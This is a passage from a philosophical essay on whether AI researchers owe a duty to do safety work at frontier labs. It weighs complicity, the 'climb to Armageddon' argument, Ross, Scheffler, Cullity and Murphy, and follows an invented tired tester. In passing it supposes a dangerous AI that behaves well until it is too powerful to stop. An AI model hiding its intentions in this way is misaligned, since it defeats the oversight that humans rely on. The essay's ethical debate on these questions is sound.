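His friends could reply that they would like somebody to do the work but would rather OpenAI stopped. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected similarly that he had ignored the option of working against harmful companies, for example by lobbying for an international treaty to restrain them all. Carlsmith's job can be permissible without being the best one available. But on Lepora and Goodin's account, complicity is justified if it is the *only* way to achieve the good in question. So someone at a harmful lab ought to be able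 to name some good that she couldn't do from outside. Access to unreleased models might qualify.

### When safety work adds to the danger

Carlsmith's reply assumes that safety work makes the world safer. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne present an argument that it makes the world more dangerous. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for some chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because it would help her climb higher, and the fall would then kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

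Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect something we do to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

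The argument's conclusion is that nobody should do safety work. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilised instruments don't become more dangerous every year. Cappelen and his colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and challenge readers to identify the false premise. They consider three replies and find none easy to defend.

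An optimist might reject the first premise because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Defenders of the view answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices and has to be nearly perfect, while destruction doesn't require precision. If AI helps with safety, safety might roughly keep pace with the danger, but a very powerful system could do terrible damage in a brief period when safety fell behind.

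Others might try to limit the damage from a failure, as a net limits the damage from a fall. Cappelen and his colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing antiviral drugs. But they think damage is often harder to undo than to prevent, and that a measure that also delays the failure may make it worse. They concede that handles fixed to the rock face might be a great idea, because the climber could use them both to climb and to break her fall.

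The remaining reply is to look beyond the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. We should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be on the town. Cappelen and his colleagues agree, but they doubt that AI is similar, because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen whatever we do, and an early accident might lead people to take precautions.

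The argument seems weakest here. A climber who breaks her ankle goes home, but a company whose model causes an accident still has the model, and its competitors still have theirs. Suppose an early accident would kill a million people and a later one would kill all eight billion. If the early accident would end AI development for good, preventing it would increase expected deaths unless safety work also cut the chance of the later one to below one in 8,000. If development would continue anyway, letting the early accident happen would add a million deaths and prevent none. So the conclusion depends on how people would react to an accident, which none of the four premises covers.

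In another paper, written with Simon Goldstein, Cappelen and Hawthorne suggested that accidents could serve as warning shots, and that it might be better to let some happen and use them to win support for a ban on dangerous research. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, in *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), agree that a ban may be necessary but doubt that it is morally permissible to make serious accidents more likely in order to get one. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a large one might come too late. The most dangerous system might give no warning at all, behaving well until it was too powerful to stop. They add that people who have done nothing to prevent an accident will find it hard to campaign on it convincingly. A tester who deliberately let a fault through would have this problem and, much more seriously,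 would bear some responsibility for any deaths the fault caused.

### Helping the labs go faster and look better

Rogero's criticism is more practical and applies only to safety work in the labs. He objects that most of this work either enables the labs to build the next model or gives them an excuse for building it. He recommends independent groups such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and thinks the most urgent need is for people in policy.

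His examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind the raters prefer. Rogero calls it a major breakthrough for marketable chatbots. Sterri and Skjelbred agree that techniques like this were arguably crucial to the commercial success of AI. Rogero also thinks that developers can use tests for dangerous abilities as targets for making a model more capable. He credits the labs with some landmark safety research but points out that they put far more effort into making AI powerful. If a discovery can improve both safety and capability, he expects a lab to use it for both, and a researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to take it elsewhere.

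A safety team can also improve a lab's reputation. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that looking serious about safety helps a lab attract idealistic recruits, gain influence with politicians and improve its image with customers. Carlsmith worried that joining Anthropic would signal more approval of it than he felt, and he published his essay partly to prevent that. Most employees don't publish such an essay, so outsiders may take their presence as an endorsement.

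A commenter on the forum post replied that if worried people stayed away, the labs would still advertise their concern for safety, a little less effectively, and would employ only people who worried less. The post argued that working at a lab should not be considered only as an individual decision. If career advisers stopped recommending jobs at the labs, a whole community would see that it no longer approved of the labs. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, the main target of this criticism, answered that working in a lab, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers.

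Some safety techniques have fairly clearly helped to sell AI products, but it is much less clear that the world would be safer if the labs had sold cruder products instead. Neither side has measured these effects.

### Refusing some work or all of it

The arguments from consent and complicity support refusing to do capabilities work much better than they support refusing to work for a frontier lab in any role. If a company is doing a grave wrong by building more powerful models, its capabilities researchers contribute to that wrong most directly. Some of them may do enough good to justify their part in it. The commenter on the forum post thought so, because capabilities staff may see more of what the company is developing, and because their colleagues can't dismiss them as people paid to worry. But if they can do good only by holding back, as George would, that is a weak justification for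 contributing so much.

To show that nobody should work at a lab in any role, the critics need to show that safety jobs there do more harm than good, and this varies from job to job. Guarding a model against theft does little to make it more capable, while training it to follow instructions also improves the product. A researcher who joins a lab to do only safety work may also find that her employer won't let her. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* warns that managers can order safety staff to do research they never agreed to, and that those who refuse may lose their jobs. Before accepting a safety post, a researcher should probably decide which orders she would refuse.

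The argument about the climber counts against safety work wherever people do it, so it would require a third kind of refusal. A researcher who found the argument convincing couldn't satisfy it by moving her safety research to a university.

### What the view asks of the tired tester

Someone who holds this view would tell the researcher in the invented case to resign, even if she were well rested. On this view, her tests catch faults but also help a company release models it has no right to build. If her replacement is less careful, he and the company are responsible for what he misses. Rogero would presumably want her to continue safety research at the university, whereas anyone persuaded by the story of the climber would prefer that she teach statistics.

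This would be good advice if she designed the models. But she tests them, so whether she should follow it depends on what the company does with her results and whether she could do as much good from outside. If the company fixes the faults she finds, and nobody could find them without access to unreleased models, she has the kind of justification that Lepora and Goodin require. If it releases the models despite the faults and mentions her tests in its advertising, she is lending her name to something she believes is wrong, and she should leave.

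## The view that the duty is weighty but has exceptions

Suppose the only safety work open to a researcher is inside a dangerous project. Then "always do safety work" and "never help a dangerous project" can't both be absolute duties, because she breaks one by taking the job and the other by declining it. Many researchers can avoid this conflict by working elsewhere, but someone whose skill is testing unreleased models may not be able to.

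The simplest way to resolve a conflict between the duty to do safety work and the duty not to add to the danger from AI is to treat only the second as absolute, which makes an exception to the first. The moderate view treats neither as absolute. An able researcher has both duties, and the circumstances determine which matters more. Most people reason about their other obligations this way.

### Several duties and no ranking

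Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, lists seven kinds of duty. People should keep their promises, make up for their wrongs, return kindnesses, see that happiness goes to those who deserve it, help others, improve themselves, and avoid injuring anyone. A single act often falls under several of these duties. Ross compares them to the forces on a moving body. Gravity still pulls on the body when another force is stronger, and the body's path depends on all the forces.

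Ross has no formula for weighing duties against each other, only rough priorities. The duty not to injure people is usually stricter than the duty to help them, so we may not steal from one person to give to another. Promises usually come before doing good. If keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, Ross would keep it. A much larger gain would justify breaking it, but he doesn't say how much larger. A person has to study her situation and form a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is more pressing.

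The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) reports John Rawls's complaint that a theory with several principles and no way to weigh them is "but half a conception". Under such a theory, two colleagues at a lab could agree about every fact, disagree about whether one of them should resign, and have no further arguments to offer each other. Ross answers that his rivals have the same problem. A utilitarian who values both knowledge and pleasure must also judge which is the greater good without a formula. This is a fair reply to those rivals, but it doesn't give the two colleagues a way to settle their disagreement.

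On Ross's account, a duty still has consequences when another duty outweighs it. Someone who rightly breaks a promise feels compunction, rather than shame or repentance, and ought to make it up to the other person somehow. So a researcher who rightly leaves a safety team halfway through a project still owes her colleagues a proper handover. One who rightly stays at a dangerous company still owes something to the people it endangers, and she might start by being honest with them about the risk.

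A duty can also lapse without being outweighed by another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from one of Ross's critics, W. A. Pickard-Cambridge. Chuck promises to replace a string on Peter's violin. Before Chuck does so, Peter falls ill and will never be able to play again. Chuck no longer has to replace the string, and he has nothing to make up for. Ross thought both men had understood the promise to depend on Peter being able to play.

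### What kind of duty safety work is

Ross describes Kant as holding a different view, that perfect duties, such as telling the truth and paying debts, allow no exception in favour of imperfect duties, such as relieving distress. A general duty to help make AI safer looks imperfect, because there are many ways to help and nobody can do all of them. A tester who has promised to finish a report by Friday has a perfect duty to do so. The duty not to help with a wrong also looks perfect, since it leaves no choice about when or how much to comply.

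If safety work is an imperfect duty, Kant's ordering makes it too weak. Imagine that a tester has promised to return a borrowed bicycle by six. At half past five, she discovers that a model due for release that evening will explain how to make a nerve agent. She should obviously stay and report the fault, even if that means returning the bicycle late. Ross's theory gives the right answer because it lets a serious need to help outweigh a trivial promise.

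But Ross is stricter than he first appears, because he allows an exception to a duty only when another duty outweighs it. He thinks that a person with no special obligation, such as a promise or a debt of gratitude, ought to do whatever produces the most good. A graduate who has made no promises might therefore have to take the most useful safety job she could get, even if she would mildly prefer to be an architect.

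Anyone who wants the duty to be weighty without governing a person's whole career needs both Ross's explanation of how a serious danger can override a promise and Kant's imperfect duties, which leave room to choose how and when to help. Kant thought this room allowed one such duty to limit another, as when a person's love for her parents limits what she does for her neighbours, but didn't allow exceptions at will.

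### Thresholds for breaking a rule

Threshold deontologists would deny that the prohibition on helping a dangerous project is absolute, though someone could accept all this about the duty to help and still think it is. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, explains their view using killing and torture as examples. On their view, it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but killing him becomes permissible, or even mandatory, when it would save enough people.

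It is difficult to decide where to put the threshold. If it is 1,000 lives, a person must let 999 people die when she could save them by killing one, but may kill him if one more person is in danger. There seems to be no reason to set the threshold there instead of at 900 or 5,000. A threshold could also give her a reason to push another bystander into danger, so that the total reaches 1,000 and she may save them all. Alexander suspects that deontologists added thresholds only to escape examples that would otherwise refute them.

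Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, replies in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) that when obligations conflict, the most stringent one prevails. The duty to prevent deaths becomes more stringent as the number of deaths grows, while the duty not to kill this particular man stays the same. On this account, the threshold is the point where the first duty overtakes the second, not something added to the theory. We may be unable to find that point exactly, but we also can't say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald.

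This seems to answer the charge that thresholds are arbitrary, but it makes threshold deontology look much like Ross's theory, which an absolutist will regret. The more useful point for a researcher is that a slight gain is not enough to meet a threshold. Suppose a job at a lab would contribute to ten deaths and prevent twelve. Someone who counts only consequences would favor taking it, because it saves two lives overall. A threshold deontologist would probably forbid it, but might allow it if the job prevented 10,000 deaths. So a researcher who thinks her work at a dangerous company does a little more good than harm has not yet justified it.

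### Absolute rules and small risks

Little of what AI researchers do is certain to hurt anybody, so an absolute rule against killing needs to cover acts that only might kill. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, but nobody can tell whether he means to kill them or has no idea what he is doing. If he means to kill them, shooting him defends them. If he has no idea, shooting him deliberately kills an innocent man, which the absolutist forbids however many people it would save.

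An absolutist who forbids every act that has any chance of killing an innocent person must forbid driving to work. The obvious alternative is to forbid only acts whose chance of killing someone exceeds a limit, say 1%. Suppose a tester has ten models to approve, and each approval carries an independent 0.2% chance of letting through a fatal fault. The chance that at least one of the ten kills somebody is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%. If approving all ten counts as a single act, the rule forbids it, even though it allows each approval on its own.

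Häggström's worry about the Faust parameter was that small risks add up. The absolutist's rule has the further problem that it both allows and forbids the same conduct. Ross's view avoids this problem because a risk of 0.2% can count for about a tenth as much as a risk of 2%, whether the tester considers the approvals separately or together.

Absolutists have several replies. They might count the risks that a person has already run. Five approvals carry a total risk of just under 1%, and a sixth would raise it to about 1.2%, so the tester must stop after five. But if the first five models turned out to be harmless, her earlier approvals don't make the sixth any more dangerous. A colleague who had never approved anything could approve it instead, and the public would be no safer.

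They might instead apply the limit to whole plans. Someone who takes a job that will involve ten approvals is choosing a 2% risk from the start, and the rule forbids her to take it. This is consistent, but it forbids too much. If a bus driver has a two-in-a-million chance of killing someone each day she works, her risk over 40 years of 250 working days is also about 2%. It would be odd if she were allowed to drive for ten years but not for forty.

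The best reply is probably that the absolute rule has always applied only to intentional killing. Risks then fall under an ordinary duty of care, which people can weigh against other things. This doesn't help with the skier, because whoever shoots him certainly intends to kill him. It does solve the tester's problem, but it also means the absolute rule would seldom apply at a frontier lab, since the work there rarely involves intentional killing.

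A flat rule against working for certain companies is simple to apply, because a person either works for one or doesn't, but somebody has to decide which companies it covers. If a company is included because of the risk it imposes, that decision requires the same arithmetic the rule might seem to avoid.

### When the reason for the work has gone

If the duty to do safety work can give way, its defenders need to explain when. These are the most plausible exceptions:

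- The work no longer reduces the danger.
- It serves mainly as cover for the company.
- The researcher could do it better elsewhere.
- It requires deceit.
- It is ruining her health.
- A stronger duty conflicts with it.

If the work no longer reduces the danger, the duty lapses, as Chuck's promise did when Peter could no longer play. But a researcher can easily misjudge this. A tester who finds nothing wrong with three models in a row may feel useless, but her work can still be useful, just as a smoke alarm is useful in a house that has never caught fire. A better test is what the company would do if she found a problem. If it has ignored her last four serious findings, she has good evidence that it will ignore the next one. If the models have become too clever for her tests, she should see whether she can write harder ones before she gives up. If she can't, she should tell the people who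 still rely on the results.

Safety work serves mainly as cover when its chief effect is to reassure people about a release that would have gone ahead unchanged. Nearly all safety work reassures somebody, so some reassurance can't be enough for an exception. One useful test is whether the company would publish a bad result. If it publishes a researcher's reports whatever they contain, people who trust them are relying on real evidence, but if it publishes only the favourable ones, she is helping to mislead those people. She is free to stop work that is merely pointless, but work that misleads people about a danger may injure them, and then she probably has to stop.

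Leaving to do the work better elsewhere is hardly an exception, because a researcher who moves from a lab to an independent institute is still fulfilling her duty. If the duty is imperfect and she has made no commitments, the new job doesn't even have to be better, as long as it is a serious contribution. But a researcher who has promised to see a set of tests through to a release shouldn't leave halfway because another group has offered her work that is 0.1% more useful. Ross used the same margin in his example and thought it far too small to justify breaking a promise.

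### When another duty is stronger

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross thinks that lying is wrong because it injures the person who hears the lie and because it breaks an implicit promise, made by entering into a conversation, to say what one really thinks. Both reasons apply if a manager tells a tester to leave a failed test out of a report to a regulator. Deceit also ruins the work, because a safety report is useless to readers who can't believe it.

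This exception gives the tester a reason to leave her job only if she can't do it honestly. Keeping quiet about a security flaw until engineers have fixed it isn't deceit. The duty of honesty isn't absolute either, since she could surely lie to a thief who asked where the company stores its most dangerous model. If she is told to lie in one report, she has a reason to refuse to write it, but she may be able to go on testing.

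An exception for ill health is harder for Ross to justify than one might expect. He thinks a person has some duty to produce her own pleasure, as she does any other good, although people rarely think of it as a duty. A researcher's misery therefore counts, but no more than a stranger's, and it may seem minor compared with a real chance of saving many lives. The exception is clear when illness makes her bad at the job, because she is then like the surgeon who has been awake for thirty hours. If she still does the job well but it is making her ill, defenders of the exception have to claim that people may give their own lives some extra weight. Most of us believe this, and I doubt the moderate view can do without it. She should still find out whether a few months' leave or a shorter week would be enough.

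The last exception covers duties to particular people. Suppose that a safety researcher's father is dying and has nobody else to look after him. The right comparison is between caring for him and the work she would miss, because humanity's survival doesn't depend on whether she takes time off. The payroll engineer's career in safety would be equivalent to saving 80 lives. If that career lasts 30 years, six months is a sixtieth of it, or about 1.3 lives. If her career is worth only 1.6 lives, because it might well do harm instead, six months is worth about 0.03 lives.

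At 0.03 lives, she should clearly go to her father. At 1.3, the choice is harder, though many people would still think she should go. Either way, the exception lasts only as long as he needs her, and it would not apply if her brother were willing to look after him.

### Finding exceptions when it suits

A sceptic may object that, with these exceptions, anyone who wants to leave will find a reason to. "My work no longer helps" and "I could do more elsewhere" are hard to check, and both are convenient for someone with an attractive university offer. People who want to stay can find reasons just as easily. At a frontier lab, money is usually a reason to stay, and many employees are paid partly in equity (shares in the company or rights to acquire them).

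Carlsmith's announcement in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic started an argument about equity. One reader asked how he could be comfortable accepting it, since his job might lead him to conclude that it was unsafe to keep training or releasing a model, and acting on that conclusion could cost him a lot of money. An Anthropic employee who held equity replied that it had never seemed to affect decisions to argue internally for things that would cost the company a lot. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them.

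The employee admitted to being biased, but thought that colleagues, status and a reluctance to hurt people's feelings were much stronger influences than equity. That may be true, but it doesn't make the equity harmless, and it is a reason to worry about the influence of colleagues too. I think the reader who had raised the question made the best point in the exchange: people are so bad at measuring AI risk that it will rarely be obvious that a decision endangers humanity, and even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. Nearly all the exceptions to the duty depend on such evidence.

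Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the equity for the time being, keep discussing it with colleagues and friends, and give it up if he later decided he should. He mentioned the good he could do by donating the money, but also his own freedom and security, helping his family, and perhaps having children. He deserves credit for admitting that some of his reasons were personal. But his plan relies on him to decide whether the equity is distorting his judgement, and the equity might distort that decision too.

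He also discussed what companies should do. If safety staff had to refuse equity without compensation, they would take a large pay cut, and some good researchers might choose capabilities work instead. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total amount in cash. These staff would still have salaries to lose, and, as another participant noted, they could no longer tell their colleagues that they too would lose money from a delay. This still seems the best option, because it removes the most direct conflict of interest without penalising anyone for working on safety.

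None of this shows that the exceptions are mistaken. People can misuse a sound principle, and absolute rules don't prevent self-deception either. Someone who believes she must always do safety work can persuade herself that almost anything she enjoys is safety work.

### Choosing the conditions in advance

A researcher can protect herself to some extent by deciding in advance what would make her leave. Todd recommended writing this down and telling a friend. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested publicly announcing two sets of conditions. If a "yellow line" were crossed, she would seriously consider leaving, and if a "red line" were crossed, she would be committed to leaving.

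The conditions should be things she can observe. "I'll leave if the company becomes irresponsible" is nearly useless, because she will be judging its responsibility among people who think well of it. She might instead decide to resign if the company tells her to hide a failed test from a regulator, and to review her position with an outside friend if a year passes without her findings changing a release. Such conditions can also restrain someone too eager to leave. She could decide, for example, never to resign in the middle of a round of tests unless she is ill.

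The conditions may not fit future circumstances. When an interviewer asked what level of capability should make Anthropic stop, Karnofsky, speaking for himself, declined to name one. He said he would want no part in running a company whose AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he couldn't tell what the AI wanted, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. A pause might persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might laugh and carry on. He didn't think a test score could settle this.

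That is a good reason not to rely on a single number, but it leaves a great deal to the judgement of someone under pressure. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when keeping it looked harder than expected, and an employee can do the same with a private promise. A sensible compromise is to let her change a condition only if somebody outside the company, with no shares in it, agrees that circumstances have changed. The exact conditions will be somewhat arbitrary, but like a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, they are safer than having none.

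### What the tired tester may do

If the exhausted researcher's company ignores her findings, or publishes only the flattering ones, she has little reason to turn down the university's offer.

Suppose the company does act on what she finds. If she could continue useful safety research at the university, she may go once she has finished any tests she promised. If she would be teaching introductory statistics instead, she should first find out whether a proper rest would let her carry on. If it would, and the lab will give her one, she probably ought to stay for now. If she has tried resting and is still making mistakes, or if the work is seriously damaging her health, she may leave. Whichever job she leaves for, she owes her replacement a proper handover. If she recovers, she should consider whether she can help in some other way.

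## The view that most safety work goes beyond duty

On the moderate view, an able researcher needs a good reason to give up safety work. Others think she hardly needs a reason, because they regard safety work as supererogatory, like giving a kidney to a stranger. They still expect people to keep their promises and report dangerous faults, but they deny that anyone has to make a career of safety. People reach this view by different arguments, one of which depends on doubting the danger.

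### Extra weight for one's own life

Williams used his story about George to suggest that a moral theory is too demanding if it requires people to drop their own projects whenever doing so would produce more good. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, tries to answer this objection while still holding that a person may always do the most good. He lets each person give her own interests some fixed multiple of the weight she gives other people's. She may decline to do what is best as long as the good she forgoes is no more than that multiple of what she would have to sacrifice. If she makes the sacrifice anyway, she has gone beyond her duty.

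This permission covers all of a person's decisions. Scheffler rejects the simpler rule that people must do the most good half the time and may do whatever they like the other half, because it would split each person into a perfect altruist and a perfect egoist, and the egoist would be free to hurt anyone. So doing safety research for part of the week doesn't give an engineer the right to do reckless work for the rest of it.

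Scheffler doesn't say how large the multiple should be. The payroll engineer's career in safety was equivalent to saving 80 lives. Suppose leaving payroll software would make her life a tenth less valuable to her. She may then refuse only if she can count her own interests 800 times as heavily as a stranger's. If the safety career is equivalent to saving only 1.6 lives, because it might well do harm, a multiple of 16 is enough. Many people would probably accept 16. A multiple of 800 is harder to accept, because it would also let her keep her job when leaving it was certain to save 79 children from a burning school.

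Scheffler's multiple has to be much larger if people who might live in the future count too. Mogensen's *Moral demands and the far future* uses Bostrom's estimate that 10 million billion people could still be born if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million is then worth 100 million lives, and the engineer needs a multiple of a billion to stay in payroll. That multiple would also let her refuse to run a one-in-a-million risk of death to save 1,000 people for certain. Mogensen thinks that no believable multiple would permit her to stay.

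She might reply that people who never exist have lost nothing. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *AI and the falling sky* that nobody wrongs a person by failing to bring them into existence. If that is right, the value of her career returns to 80 lives. But Mogensen thinks the distant future is overwhelmingly important on many plausible theories, including some on which adding happy people has no value and the main concern is preventing miserable lives.

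### One more release

Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, thinks that giving extra weight to one's own interests doesn't solve the problem, even if we leave the future aside. However much weight a woman gives her own interests, she ought to spend ten minutes saving a stranger's life. If thousands of strangers are in danger, the next request will come as soon as she has dealt with the last. Each one takes very little of her time, but together they take up her whole life. Cullity calls this reasoning iterative, because we consider each request separately, however many she has already met.

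Suppose a manager asks a tester to stay in her job for one more release. Another month is a small sacrifice for catching a fault that might kill someone, so she agrees. The next month he asks again, and she has the same reason to agree. He could keep her in the job for decades by repeating the request.

Cullity replies that we ought to save people largely because of what they will do with their lives, such as see their friends, finish their work and enjoy themselves. We can also have a duty to help with these things directly, or even to stop someone missing a flight, if it is almost no trouble to us. But a person's interest in having something can't oblige us to help him get it if it would be wrong for him to have it. A cold man's need for a coat doesn't oblige anyone to help him take someone else's. So if people's friendships and projects oblige us to help them, it must be permissible for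 them, and for the tester too, to have friendships and projects. A duty to rescue that left her no time for any of this would contradict the reason for rescuing people.

He concludes that she may add up everything she has given up and stop once the total is large enough that other people could have had a duty to help her avoid losing it. In *Requirement* (2004), a chapter of an earlier book on what the rich owe the poor, he described the resulting way of life as demanding but not puritanical.

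Brand-Ballard, in a review of Cullity's *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, objects with an example. A man drops a bag of diamonds in a river, a few of them his own and the rest stolen. His own diamonds give a passer-by some reason to fetch the bag, although the stolen ones give her a stronger reason not to. Likewise, a drowning man's friendships could give us a reason to save him even if, by a very strict standard, he should have spent less time with his friends and more on helping others. Letting him drown wouldn't make anyone more generous. The strict standard therefore doesn't contradict itself in the way Cullity claims. This seems a good objection to Cullity's argument, but his conclusion may still be right. Most people already believe that someone who has given a great deal may at some point stop giving.

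### When everyone could die

Scheffler and Cullity both leave people room to pursue their own projects. A researcher can still weigh her projects against the demands of safety work, even though human extinction would end them along with everyone else's, because the threat to her own life adds very little to her reasons for doing that work. If her career lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in a hundred million, it lowers her own chance of dying by the same amount, which is too little to make anyone change careers.

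The other eight billion people matter far more. Imagine that one researcher could certainly save everyone by testing models for 20 years, and that nobody else could do it. Hardly anyone would think she may refuse because she would rather restore harpsichords. Scheffler's permission would stop applying long before eight billion lives were at stake. He leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, but 20 years of desk work is probably not one of them. Cullity's limit depends on how much she gives up and not on how much good she does, so taken alone it might let her refuse. According to Brand-Ballard, though, Cullity wanted only to limit the duty to help others, and left room for morality to demand extreme sacrifices for other reasons. Cullity would need one of those reasons to conclude that she must do the work.

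No actual researcher is in her position. Real researchers make small and uncertain differences, so a limit on how much they must sacrifice is much easier to defend. Even so, such a limit is somewhat one-sided. David Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* discusses Joe, who could give a kidney to someone who needs it. People say that this is too much to ask of Joe, but if he refuses, the patient loses more than Joe would have lost by donating. To excuse Joe, we have to think that his claim not to have to help is stronger than the patient's claim to be helped. Most people do think so, but it is less clear that they would if Joe's kidney could save eighty patients.

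### Two years or twenty

Someone might accept a heavy burden but object to carrying other people's. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argues that the real problem with utilitarianism's demands is their unfairness, not their size. On his principle, a person who does her part never has to do more than she would have to if everyone else did theirs.

Suppose that making AI safe will take 2,000 years of skilled work and that 1,000 people can do it. If they all comply, each of them owes two years. If only 100 comply, they would have to give 20 years each to finish the job. Murphy would still ask each of them for only two years, and he would blame the other 900 people for the 1,800 years of work left undone.

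Murphy's reason is that the 900 are responsible people who could still do their part. Treating their refusal like bad weather that the 100 have to cope with shifts their duty onto the 100. L. J. Cohen, another philosopher who defended a limit of this kind, worried about temptation, because people have less reason to be conscientious if everyone knows that those who are will make up the difference.

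Rescue cases are a problem for Murphy's principle. Two children are drowning, and two adults are near enough to save one each. One adult walks away. The other saves a child and could easily go back for the second, but the principle doesn't require her to, because she has done her half. Finley (2023) reports in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* that Murphy accepts this even about drowning children, though few others would. *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), a blog post on Murphy's view, points out that if rescuers shouldn't suffer because other people behave badly, neither should the children, who have far more to lose.

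Finley agrees that the woman has a complaint but thinks it is against the man who left. She must save the second child, and he has wronged her as well as the children. The 900 are like him. If one of them had done his two years, he would have saved the 100 about two years of their lives altogether, even though each would have finished only about a week sooner.

The 100 should do more than two years, but that doesn't mean they must do twenty. Going back for a second child takes a minute or two, while 18 more years would take up most of a career. Finley doesn't try to settle how much extra anyone must do, but thinks each person can stop once she has given up as much as she can reasonably be asked to. It seems fair to ask most of the 100 for a third year, but probably not for a fifteenth. The 900 could also help pay for the work, since they have left it to others.

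Murphy's principle offers less protection than it seems to. Mogensen points out that it considers only what people could do from now on. If the 900 had died instead of refusing, full compliance would mean 20 years from each of the survivors, and Murphy's limit would permit that demand. Murphy can correctly say that nobody has treated the survivors unfairly, but they would lose just as much of their lives. The example also assumes that the job ends after 2,000 years of work. If every further year lowers the risk a little more, a fair share might be an entire career. For reasons like these, Mogensen calls fair-share principles "toothless" against demands from the distant future.

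### People who doubt the danger

None of this matters much to a researcher who doesn't believe that AI threatens human survival. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected it to transform society over decades and thought people could stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Anyone relying on a forecast like this should keep checking it against what newer systems can do.

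Jecker and colleagues are more concerned with priorities, and argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination, which may be worst when companies in rich countries build a system and sell it in poor ones. They also warn that technology companies have a conflict of interest when they lead debates about the ethics of AI. This conflict is a reason not to rely on a lab's own estimate of the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. They don't claim that it is, and they want people to take it seriously alongside other problems.

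A researcher who doesn't fear extinction from AI may still have a duty to do safety work, because safety work includes preventing serious harm of any kind. If she can stop hospital software from misreading the scans of patients whom its developers overlooked, Singer's rescue principle applies to her as much as to someone who does fear extinction.

A researcher who also thinks the present harms are minor has fewer duties. He should test what he makes, admit its faults and refuse to build anything he has good reason to believe will hurt people. An engineer who makes lifts has the same duties to the public, and nobody thinks she has to become a full-time lift inspector.

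### People who are unsure

Many people in the field are unsure whether AI could kill everyone. Suppose the payroll engineer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the worried researchers are right, and that a safety career would do nothing useful if they are wrong. The expected value of that career falls from 80 lives to eight, still far more than payroll software achieves. But if she also has only a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, it falls to 0.16 lives. Scheffler would then let her keep her job if she may count her own interests just 1.6 times as heavily as a stranger's. Doubt about whether safety work helps therefore does more to free her from a duty to switch than doubt about the danger does.

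She probably does owe some effort to find out. Matuschak, who had long thought of AI risk as "someone else's problem", decided to form at least a tentative view before going any further with his designs. That seems right, because either mistake he might make would be worse than losing some time to thinking. A few weeks of reading and some long conversations with people who disagree with each other would be enough for most people choosing a career.

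In the meantime, the researcher should avoid steps that she can't take back. For example, she could wait to publish a powerful new technique, since she can't withdraw it once other people have copied it. She should also take easy precautions, such as having a colleague try to break her system before she releases it. Uncertainty can require small precautions like these without requiring large sacrifices, just as a driver should slow down if there might be a child behind a parked car but doesn't have to give up driving.

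### Losing a salary and losing a choice of work

People sometimes say that morality can't demand a career in safety because the work pays less. For example, a capabilities engineer who earns $600,000 a year might be able to do useful safety research for $200,000. Cullity would test this reason by asking whether other people could have a duty to help her avoid the loss. Nobody has a duty to help a person on $200,000 get another $400,000, so the pay cut is a poor reason to refuse.

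Other losses do pass the test. Cullity thinks we can have a duty to help someone with a lifelong project when we could do it easily. If the engineer has always wanted to build bridges but spent thirty years testing chatbots, she would lose something that other people ought to help her keep, even if the testing paid better. It is therefore easier to show that she must give up a high salary than that she must take or keep a particular job. If she has to leave a lab because her work there is harmful, she needn't go into safety research afterwards and can build bridges instead.

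A researcher might still have a duty to donate some of her money. Donating leaves her free to choose how she spends her days, and her donation is as useful as anybody else's. She would have to choose the recipient carefully. The organisations Mogensen suggested to readers worried about AI included OpenAI.

### What the tired tester may do on this view

The exhausted researcher in the invented case can't say that she doubts the danger, since she puts the risk at 10%, but she can still appeal to fairness and to the limits on sacrifice. On this view, she may take the university post, even to teach introductory statistics, without first trying a long rest. Staying would be admirable. Scheffler suggests, however, that a person who makes a promise ordinarily gives up the right to put her own interests first where that promise is concerned, so the researcher should finish any tests she has agreed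 to finish.

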